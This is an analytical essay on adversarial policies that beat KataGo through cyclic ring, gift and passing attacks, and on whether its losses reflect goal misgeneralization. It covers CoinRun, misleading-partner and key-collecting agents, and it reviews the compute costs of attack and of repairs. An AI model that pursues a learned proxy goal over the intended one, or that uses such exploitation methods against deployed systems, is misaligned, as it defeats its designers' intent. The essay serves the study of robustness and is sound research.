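Pelrine's wins show that the weakness does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or arrangement of stones. His opponents' replies varied, so he must have learned a general plan: set up a small group, let the program surround it, then surround the program's stones and secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The gift attack seems to leave much less room for error. Pelrine carried it out against KataGo without search, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the attacker also has to balance the value of moves across the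 board, which is hard for a person to learn.

### Rare positions without an adversary

An adversary makes these failures frequent, but Go programs also misjudge rare positions without one. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black can always win by a simple rule: if White plays between two black groups, connect them, and otherwise connect any two others. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues think this is because Black has to follow the rule for a long time, and a single lapse can lose the game.

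Ladders have also long caused trouble for Go networks, although they are often the first tactic beginners learn. Whether the chased group escapes may depend on a stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away. KataGo handles ladders only because its programmers added separate code to read them.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih et al., 2025) reports similar errors in a network that never faced an adversary. The researchers combined a small network with a search that continues until it has proved whether a group can live, and analyzed the results on seven problems from a well-known book. Because the search ends in a proof, they could be certain when the network's estimate was wrong.

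Three of the problems involve a rare pattern called *ishinoshita*, or something close to it. A player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the space where those stones were to capture stones in return. The network rates positions from −1 to 1. In one of the three, which Black wins, it gave White 0.99 after one of the moves. In another, which White wins, it gave Black 0.99 after the correct first move, and the search eventually lowered this to −0.95.

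Shih and colleagues think the pattern may have been too rare in the training data, and they suggest adding more examples of rare patterns. Rarity in training is also part of Wu's explanation for rings. The network Shih and colleagues used was much smaller than KataGo's and trained only on life-and-death problems, so its errors are weak evidence of how KataGo makes mistakes. But it predicted the wrong result with near certainty even though no opponent was exploiting it.

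## Whether the losing agent is pursuing a different goal

A program can play the same losing move because it misjudges the position or because it is pursuing a goal other than winning. KataGo's wrong estimates around rings suggest misjudgment. But researchers who study goal misgeneralization look mainly at an agent's behavior, and KataGo plays most of each lost game very well. Two papers from 2022 that define goal misgeneralization both start from agents whose reward was correct.

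### A coin and a misleading partner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill.

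Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment, then made the coin invisible as a check. The agent scored almost the same as before, so it had evidently been getting coins only by bumping into them on its way to the right.

Shah and colleagues' main example is closer to Go because it involves a second player. An agent moves around a 3D landscape and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for a correct sphere and loses reward for an incorrect one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it, which was easier than finding the order by trial and error. (Training also taught the agent to predict the partner's position, but gave no reward for following.) Shah and colleagues then swapped in a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed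 it and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though its observations included the reward it had just received.

They also turned the agent's view of the world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In both tests the reward was correct and the conditions had changed, so both are robustness failures. Only the first is goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still doing something well that an observer can name.

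KataGo's adversary and the misleading partner are both unlike the players the agent met in training, and both make a skilled agent fail without breaking any rules.

KataGo's training could also have given it a wrong goal. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training accepts some policy that pursues the substitute goal. Large rings are so rare in self-play that a goal that went wrong only around them would have lowered KataGo's average reward very little. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the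 coin.

But the theorem shows only that a wrong goal could survive, and a wrong judgment could survive in the same way.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behavior. Perhaps it is pursuing some reward function $R$. Or perhaps it is a device $d$, a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes, with no goal behind it. Let $\tau$ be the record of one episode. Its probability under each explanation is an average over all the goals, or all the devices, that the observer considers possible:

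$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible the observer found each goal or device beforehand. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The observer can then work out which goal is most likely, since

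$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The calculation was tried in a small grid where policies had learned to reach a goal square. One policy kept going to the old square after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave it a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. Another had memorized a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and its probability was 0.07.

Nobody can do this calculation for KataGo. Langosco and colleagues admit that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, and that multi-agent systems don't fit the framework naturally. One can still ask which answer is more likely, but that depends on how one expects an agent that aims to win to behave.

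A popular assumption is that an agent pursuing reward $R$ produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau\mid R)\propto e^{R(\tau)}$. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, any won game is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as probable as any lost one. Each defeat is therefore some evidence against the idea that KataGo aims to win. Langosco and colleagues mention the alternative of training a learning algorithm on $R$ and observing its behavior. When the reward is for winning at Go, this produces programs much like KataGo, which misjudge rings of stones. KataGo's blunders would then be what an observer should expect from an agent trained to win.

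On the second assumption, KataGo could meet the literal definition even if its most probable goal were winning, because its reward is low and its play is goal-directed. That can't be the intention, and Langosco and colleagues also say in words that the agent must appear to optimize some different reward $R'\neq R$. Anyone applying their definition to KataGo therefore has to name $R'$ and show that it explains the lost games better than winning does.

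### Capability, tuning and an attributable goal

Shah and colleagues' definition omits the probabilities and covers any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

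"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" uses examples that meet three conditions: the model behaves well in training but badly in a new setting, it visibly keeps its capabilities, and it gets a nearly optimal score on some non-trivial task.

KataGo clearly meets the first condition. It also does fairly well on the second, since it plays strong moves over most of the board while it is losing, unlike the agent stuck at the top of the map. Adding a small share of training games that began from ring positions was enough tuning for it to beat the original cyclic adversary, which counts toward a retained capability under the definition.

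The retraining result may be weaker evidence than it looks, because tuning can teach a skill as well as uncover one. The CoinRun agent could obviously walk to a coin before anyone retrained it. If Wu is right about double counting, KataGo had never learned to assess a large ring, and the extra games taught it something new. Under the definition, which Shah and colleagues call provisional, KataGo would then count as having had a capability that it lacked when it lost. A modified attack also beat the retrained network, so anything it learned from the tuning may be narrow.

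Shah and colleagues deliberately added the requirement that a model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting before its failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues ask only whether the agent is goal-directed and earns low reward. Under the stricter definition, a model that couldn't achieve the intended goal has a capability failure, even if its behavior looks purposeful.

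The third condition is a bigger obstacle. Nobody has named a non-trivial goal that KataGo achieves while it loses to the cyclic adversary.

### Some candidate goals

KataGo does not seem to be pursuing the goal of keeping large groups, though that is an obvious candidate because KataGo ends up with an enormous ring. It is bad at keeping the ring, which the adversary captures, often after KataGo has ignored simple ways to save it. In this respect it differs from the agent that was good at following its misleading partner.

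A goal of building rings fits the lost games better, because KataGo does build them there. But large rings are rare in self-play, where KataGo controls both sides and could build them at any time. The adversary has to place a small group in a suitable spot and let KataGo surround it. The supposed goal doesn't explain much, because it appears only when an opponent sets up the board for it.

Too much weight on the margin of victory probably doesn't explain KataGo's loss. Its search does give some weight to the size of a win, but the capture swings the score decisively to the adversary, so KataGo does badly on margin too.

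A more abstract candidate is spending as much of the game as possible in positions that KataGo's own value head rates highly, but this is hard to count as a non-trivial task. KataGo does it almost perfectly, even in the games it loses. However, any player guided by its own judgment tries to reach positions it thinks are good, so attributing this goal to KataGo adds little to saying that it plays the moves it considers best.

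In the passing attack, the losing agent is much more plausibly pursuing a different goal. In a discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo was playing to win under human rules, and succeeding. This goal is specific and far from trivial, and KataGo does achieve it in the games it loses by passing. KataGo without search therefore comes close to meeting all three conditions here.

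KataGo's behavior with search is evidence against the view that it aims to win under human rules. With a little search, it stops passing. A program with that aim would have no reason to stop when it looked further ahead, because it would still win by human counting. One of the researchers made much the same argument in that discussion, and added that training teaches the network to imitate the search. Another participant answered that such positions may have been too rare in training for the network to learn from them.

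The remaining case is the network playing without search to correct it. A reversed position would help show which rules the network aims to win under. Suppose KataGo's hopeless stones lie scattered through its opponent's territory, so that KataGo would win under the computer rules if both sides passed but would lose by human counting. The network should pass at once if it aims to win under the rules in its input, but keep playing if it aims to win under human rules.

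### What would confirm a goal

A goal should also predict choices that nobody used to identify it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that had learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. They put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score $s$ for each object should predict all of its choices:

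$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the data. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often 89.7% of the time, where guessing would get about half. The agents could easily have behaved erratically, since training had rewarded them for reaching one object and had never required them to choose between these pairs. Shape generally mattered more to them than color, and agents trained on two goals in turn often still valued features of the first.

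Researchers could run a similar test on KataGo, using positions in which winning, keeping the largest group and increasing the margin each require a different move. If a preference for keeping the largest group predicted KataGo's moves in new positions, and predicted them better than a preference for winning did, that would be good evidence that KataGo is pursuing a different goal.

The positions would have to be ones that KataGo evaluates correctly. Otherwise it might keep the group only because its value head wrongly predicts that doing so will win. If the value head rated keeping the group as losing and another move as winning, and KataGo still kept the group, misjudgment could not explain the choice. The agent with the misleading partner nearly meets this standard, because it kept following while its own observations showed it losing reward. But in the games KataGo loses to the cyclic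 adversary, its value head typically predicts a win until shortly before the capture.

### The value head as a goal

This test assumes that KataGo's judgment is separate from its goal, which a defender of the goal reading can deny. KataGo searches for moves that lead to positions its value head rates highly, so that rating plays the role of a goal. On this view, a wrong value estimate is a wrong goal, and if the value head overrates closed rings, KataGo will competently steer toward them.

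Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define goals broadly enough to support this. In their definition, an agent plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. The representations can be learned reward models or something less explicit that plays the same role. They give AlphaZero, whose network learned human chess concepts such as king safety, as an example of a planning agent that learned to represent outcomes. A faulty concept of a safe group in Go would seem to be such a representation too.

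Agents can also learn to pursue something that is normally only a means to reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. KataGo may similarly have learned to seek positions that look secure, whether or not they are, because such positions nearly always led to a win in training.

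The most relevant evidence comes from inside the CoinRun agent, which has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on images from different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall at the end passable, the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. If it had been seeking what the critic rated highest, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

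This result supports the goal reading in one way. Langosco and colleagues say that the critic has a proxy objective, though a critic only estimates what will happen, as KataGo's value head does. If their description is fair, it is hard to see why it wouldn't apply to the value head too. KataGo also uses its value head to choose moves, while the CoinRun agent acts without its critic, so a faulty estimate can harm KataGo's play more directly.

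The same result also shows that an agent's value estimates can mislead us about its goal. Judging by its value estimates, the CoinRun agent should have stopped at the wall, but it never did. KataGo's two heads should agree more closely, because its policy head learns to copy a search that uses the value head. But without search, KataGo plays from the policy head alone and still loses every game to the cyclic adversary, so bad value estimates during play can't fully explain its losses.

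### A wrong belief about who wins

The natural reply is that the value head is trained to predict the actual result of the game, so 99% confidence in a game that KataGo goes on to lose is an error by the standard it was trained on. Wang and colleagues measured this error with the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as a prediction gives less probability to what happened. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty stayed higher than in self-play for most of the game, and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. A preference for rings would be one that KataGo's designers didn't want, but it could not be false in this way.

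The description of Go in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) supports this reply. A program has an exact model of the game, which takes about a page of code, but computing the best move from it is infeasible, so a large neural network approximates the answer. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what it rewards. The rules give KataGo's search both, but it lacks the ability to work out their consequences, which is much closer to a capability than to a goal.

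Even so, predicting a fact doesn't by itself make something a belief rather than a goal. A learned reward model also predicts a fact, how much reward the agent will get, and Ngo and colleagues treat a systematic bias in such a model as a source of wrong goals. But more planning can correct an error in KataGo's value head but not one in a learned reward model. An agent that plans with a learned reward model evaluates every imagined future with that model, so planning further can't reveal the bias. KataGo's value head stands in for calculation that the search hasn't done, and when the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the score given by the rules instead of the value head's estimate.

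*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows what happens when a reward function mixes up what is valuable in itself with what is only useful. In its example, an agent can stay at a useful intermediate state or move on to its real goal, which gives a large reward $M$ but commits it to a very long time in another state afterward. If the reward function also gives $M/20$ for each step at the intermediate state, the agent earns more on average by staying there and never reaching the goal.

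KataGo's search avoids this fault because it averages the evaluations at the ends of the lines it explores, rather than adding up the value head's ratings from one move to the next. If it added them up, the program could do well by staying in overrated positions. Training counts only the final result, so KataGo gains nothing from having had a 99% rating for most of a game that it lost.

The two labels overlap in some agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set themselves intermediate targets and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that wrongly thinks a target is feasible will pursue something it should have rejected. This looks like a goal error, but it happens because the agent misjudges what it can do, which is a capability error. According to the paper, correcting these estimates reduces both kinds of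 misgeneralization.

One could reasonably call KataGo's ring a bad intermediate target of this kind, but KataGo seems to pursue it only as a way of winning. When enough search shows that a move will lose the ring and the game, KataGo often switches to a winning move.

### What better planning does to the error

Ngo and colleagues offer a practical reason for separating the two kinds of misgeneralization, which also works as a test. Consider an agent that plans with two learned models:

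$$p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(r_t\mid s_t)$$

One model predicts the next state $s_t$ from the previous state and action, and another predicts the reward $r_t$. Improving the state predictions should reduce capability errors. But if the reward predictions are systematically biased, better state predictions can make goal errors worse, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

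KataGo already has a perfect model of what each move does, so the nearest equivalent to improving that model is to give it more search. More search helps KataGo against all three attacks, even the cyclic one. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic adversary's win rate fell as search increased, and that the decline was clearer for a weaker version of the adversary. If KataGo were pursuing closed rings as a goal, extra search might at some point have helped the adversary by making KataGo better at reaching them, but these results show no sign of that.

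The test is not conclusive. The cyclic adversary wins every game when KataGo doesn't search, so adding search could not have made KataGo's results worse. Ngo and colleagues also say only that better planning could increase goal errors, so an improvement doesn't strictly rule out such errors.

Extra search improves KataGo's planning, but it also makes KataGo less dependent on the value head, because more lines of play reach the end of the game or at least the capture of the ring. In the example from Ngo and colleagues, by contrast, the biased reward model keeps its full influence. A closer parallel would give KataGo more search but stop every line before the capture, so that the value head rates all of them. KataGo might well play worse under those conditions. But a program that wrongly believed its ring was safe would get worse for the same reason, so this experiment would measure the damage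 done by the value head without showing whether to call its error a belief or a goal.

The two are easier to tell apart with unlimited search. Suppose a Go program valued large groups, so that its search scored each finished game by the size of the largest group left on the board. With unlimited search, it would protect that group as well as possible, even when this meant losing a game it could have won. KataGo's search always scores a won game above a lost one, so with unlimited search it would save its rings whenever it needed them to win, however badly its value head misjudged them.

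In the comments on the post by Gleave and colleagues, one of the researchers pointed out that tree search has worst-case guarantees only in the limit of infinite search. KataGo never gets near that limit. More search would eventually correct its error, but the amount needed isn't feasible during a game, so a practical repair has to change what the network has learned.

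## What the attempted repairs reveal

Researchers have tried to change what Go networks learn by adding ring positions to the training games, training against one adversary after another, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. The results are evidence about the cause of the failures. If the specification is at fault, correcting the reward or the rules should help. If the agent has rarely encountered certain positions, training on them should help. If the network's design prevents it from evaluating those positions correctly, a different design should help.

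This reasoning can mislead, because a repair may work without removing the cause. If KataGo's developers had added a bonus for every ring it saved, it might well have stopped losing rings, but that would not show that +1 for a win was the wrong reward. The patch that kept KataGo from passing too early did not correct its mistaken evaluations. New training data can fix a wrong goal as well as a wrong judgment, so its success doesn't show which was at fault. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels, for example, helped an agent that already had the skill it needed. A repair may also fail only because it was too small.

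### Starting games from ring positions

In mid-December 2022, after an early version of the cyclic attack had appeared, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way, but they did not change the reward.

Wang and colleagues then ran their original adversary against the new networks as KataGo's developers released them, and the adversary's results got steadily worse. Against the May 2023 network, it won 119 of 2,050 games when KataGo used one visit per move, and none of 50 at 32 visits. With only 50 games, the true win rate could still be several percent, but that is far below the 97% the same adversary had achieved against the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

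The researchers then trained the adversary against the retrained networks for 1,155 more GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day of computing on one V100 graphics processor), about half as much as its original training. It then won 188 of 400 games, or 47%, against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, it had moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

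Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute than it had against the older networks, so they thought that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues tested later networks that had received more of it. By then the share of games starting from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent, as players online found other ways to set up a ring. In February 2024 KataGo's developer also added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' attacks, a cyclic attack and the gift attack.

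The table shows how the strongest cyclic adversary did against each network. From May 2023 on, the researchers had fine-tuned the adversary after the developers began adding ring positions.

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
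| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The rise after May 2023 does not show that the extra training did harm, because the later adversaries had trained for longer in total and the later networks had a new design. But nothing in the table suggests that exploiting KataGo was starting to take too much compute to be practical. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network began as a copy of the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only about 290 more GPU-days, while KataGo's own training had used about 41,500 by then.

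In their summary of the repair, Tseng and colleagues say that the original adversary never beat the defended network, but that fine-tuning it using 8% of the compute spent on the defense raised its win rate to 92%. The 92% presumably comes from games in which KataGo searched less, because at 4,096 visits their highest win rate against these networks was 75%.

The new adversary built a larger, more oblong ring than the old one did. So KataGo had learned to handle the rings in its training positions and enough similar ones to defeat the old adversary, but not rings in general.

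### Nine rounds of attack and defense

A few tenths of a percent is a small share, and KataGo's developer had to keep its ordinary play strong. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some of that strength. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the network until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat it again. While the network was training, 18% of its games were against the frozen adversary and the rest were self-play.

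At 256 visits, the network soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained against. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd against an opponent that plays so badly. With 16 visits or more, it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too.

That last result rules out an explanation suggested by a commenter in the online discussion where Wu set out his theory of double counting. The commenter suggested that a convolutional network might never learn to recognize rings at all. It would learn to guard against them in one corner, the adversary would move to another, and the network would forget the first corner while it learned the second. The adversaries did keep changing the ring's size and position, and especially the small group inside it. But the network did not forget, because its training data still included games from every earlier round.

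The network remained vulnerable to the next attack. After the ninth round, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary once more, and it won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary, including all its earlier versions, took 26% as much compute as training the network. For comparison, an attacker who used as much compute as the network could train an equally strong player and expect to win half the games without finding any weakness.

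The original adversary had trained against each successive version of the network, so the network might still have been robust to other adversaries. To check this, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to build rings and giving it no access to the networks from the intermediate rounds. It learned its own cyclic attack and won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits, after using less than 5% as much compute.

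This attack won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. A third adversary won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when the network searched more. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat the 2022 network at high visits, so nine rounds of training did make low-compute attacks less effective against a network that searches a lot.

The repairs also seem to have weakened the network in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the 2022 network beat the final one in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points. This fits the idea that a real network may have to give up some accuracy in common positions to gain it in rare ones, although some of the loss could come from how Tseng and colleagues resumed training. KataGo's official networks kept getting stronger while training on far fewer ring positions.

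### Replacing the convolutional network

If convolutions cause the failure, more data may never fully fix it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a 16-layer vision transformer, with a training method otherwise similar to KataGo's. It learned only from games against itself, so it could not have inherited weaknesses from a convolutional program.

The transformer won two of three games against Go professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page on the researchers' website, puts it just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of games to a version of the cyclic adversary that had been fine-tuned against it. Fine-tuning the adversary took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

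The transformer had the same weakness before any fine-tuning. This answers the objection that the attack was bound to target that weakness because it began from an adversary that already knew how to build rings. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its rate against ELF OpenGo. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

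The test is less decisive about other transformers. This one used less than 3% as much compute as the June 2022 KataGo network, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would withstand the attack. They conclude that convolutions are not the cause of the weakness, but it seems safer to say that convolutions are not necessary for it, since they could still make it worse.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a hybrid network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. The network cut the success rate of a cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91% and the mean squared error in recognizing rings from 2.58 to 1.07. It also became stronger at ordinary Go.

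This result helps with the dispute about what counts as the specification. If the objective was right all along, a better learner should be harder to exploit, and the hybrid was harder to exploit. But Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid's test as using a set of cyclic positions from the earlier work on KataGo. The retrained KataGo networks also did well against old attacks, so a new adversary might have done much better against the hybrid.

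### Too little experience, or too little learned from it

Changing the training data helped every time, as long as the attack stayed the same. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, even though its reward for wins and losses stayed the same. A faulty reward would not have corrected its behavior like this.

It remains unclear why the lessons were so narrow. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, partly because it gives an agent little reason to explore and partly because they ruled out convolutions. But they also mention another explanation that their results leave open. The weakness may come from deep learning more generally, if networks with or without convolutions tend to learn a shortcut that nearly always works.

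The result of the nine rounds of training is hard to explain by self-play alone. Nearly a fifth of the network's training games were against an opponent that built rings, and it still lost to a ring with a slightly different group inside. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and the new attacks no harder to defend against. An amateur can stop any of the cyclic attacks on KataGo and the transformer almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. The network had plenty of examples but learned much less from them than a person would have.

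Someone who blames self-play can answer that the many examples lacked variety. Each adversary settled on one way of winning and repeated it, so the network saw about nine kinds of attack.

Wu's comments in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, online by August 2026, show how few that is. A fight around a ring may depend on how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how large the eyes are, whether a ko is involved, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once. Ten such features with two possible values each would give 1,024 combinations. Wu thinks a network can learn most of these cases from examples but will still fail when the ring is large enough and the features combine in the wrong way.

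He also describes a rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players judge whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four points diagonally next to it the opponent controls. If the opponent controls at least two, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the player to fill it in. But a ring with two eyes that look false can still be alive, because its stones are also connected around the other side of the ring. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and it also fools people until somebody explains it.

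This rule would make a ring look weaker than it is, whereas double counting makes it look safer. If a network uses both, no single correction (such as rating rings as less safe) would repair it. That could help explain why the network has to learn so many cases separately, though nobody has shown that KataGo's network contains either rule.

Wu blames both the scarcity of data and the way networks generalize, and the repairs support him. The worse a network generalizes, the more kinds of ring it has to see in training, and self-play determines how many it sees. A network that could learn the concept from a few games could have learned it from ordinary self-play, where large rings are rare but not absent. Even a network that generalizes as poorly as KataGo's could in principle become safe if its opponents produced enough kinds of ring.

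This pattern is also modest evidence against a single wrong goal. If KataGo had been seeking rings for their own sake, training that removed that goal should have protected it against rings of most shapes. But the failures depend on details that should be irrelevant to that goal, such as the size of the group inside the ring. The evidence is only modest because a goal could be narrow enough to depend on such details.

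### Training against a population

One way to get more variety is to train against a population of opponents instead of copies of the current agent. Wang and colleagues list several such methods that may be more robust than self-play but require more computation. These include population-based training, which Czempin and Gleave had applied to adversarial policies in 2022, and the league DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program.

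Another method on their list, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), shows the idea most clearly. It keeps a collection of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and plays them against one another. From the results it works out an equilibrium mix $\mu$, which gives each policy a probability such that no other mix of the same policies would do better against it. It then trains a new policy to beat that mix,

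$$\pi_{n+1}\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i\,J(\pi,\pi_i)$$

adds it to the collection and repeats. A policy that wins only by building rings would get into the collection if it beat the current mix. The next policy would then have to deal with it, and the designers would never need to know that rings were a problem. Tseng and colleagues hope that such a method could discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train them away automatically.

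They did not test this idea, but their nine rounds are a rough, small version of it, since the network's training data kept games from every previous adversary. The outcome suggests that a population has to be large and varied before it protects against opponents outside it. Building a large population takes a lot of compute, and in their experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Each round's adversary used more than 500 GPU-days on average, so training a hundred more at that rate would take more compute than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024.

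Tseng and colleagues therefore propose looking for ways to produce attacks with less compute. One is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker disturbs the network's internal activations instead of playing whole games to reach a bad position. That could expose a network to many more failures, but the disturbances might not correspond to anything that can happen on a board.

Other methods aim for an equilibrium without a population. Programs using counterfactual regret minimization, which adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done, have beaten professional poker players, but the method has difficulty with games as large as Go. DeepNash uses a related idea that scales to the board game Stratego, whose game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. However, DeepNash only approximates an equilibrium, and a method that moves toward one in theory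 may still rely on a network that evaluates positions poorly if they were rare in training.

Another option is to let KataGo keep learning while someone tries to exploit it, so that an attack would have to keep working as KataGo changed. This changes the threat model, which assumes a frozen victim, and it wouldn't help people who download a fixed copy.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues' latest figures are for the May 2024 network, and KataGo has changed considerably since. In July 2026, KataGo's training website listed more than 95 million training games and a very strong large network that had joined the run that April. By August 2026, KataGo had also released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings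 in complicated fights.

None of this shows how the new networks would do against an adversary. The ratings on KataGo's website come from games between KataGo networks, and if they all misjudge the same rings, those games will hardly ever reveal it. The new transformers are surely much stronger than the one Tseng and colleagues trained in 2024, but that network's failure is a reason not to assume that the design makes them safe.

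In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he calls the underlying problem unsolved, since nobody knows a reliable way to make networks robust to such positions.

In July 2026, KataGo lost a three-game series for a different reason, ordinary strong play by an opponent with a handicap in his favor. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each game with two extra stones. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points, as International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports, by settling a large part of the board early and then defending his lead. He went on to win the series, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called a first. Pelrine,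 a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones, because he knew about rings.

The match therefore gives some evidence of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human in normal play, but very little about whether it is still exploitable. Testing that would require training a new adversary against a 2026 network. Existing adversaries would not be enough, because the May 2023 network also looked safe until Wang and colleagues resumed training their adversary.
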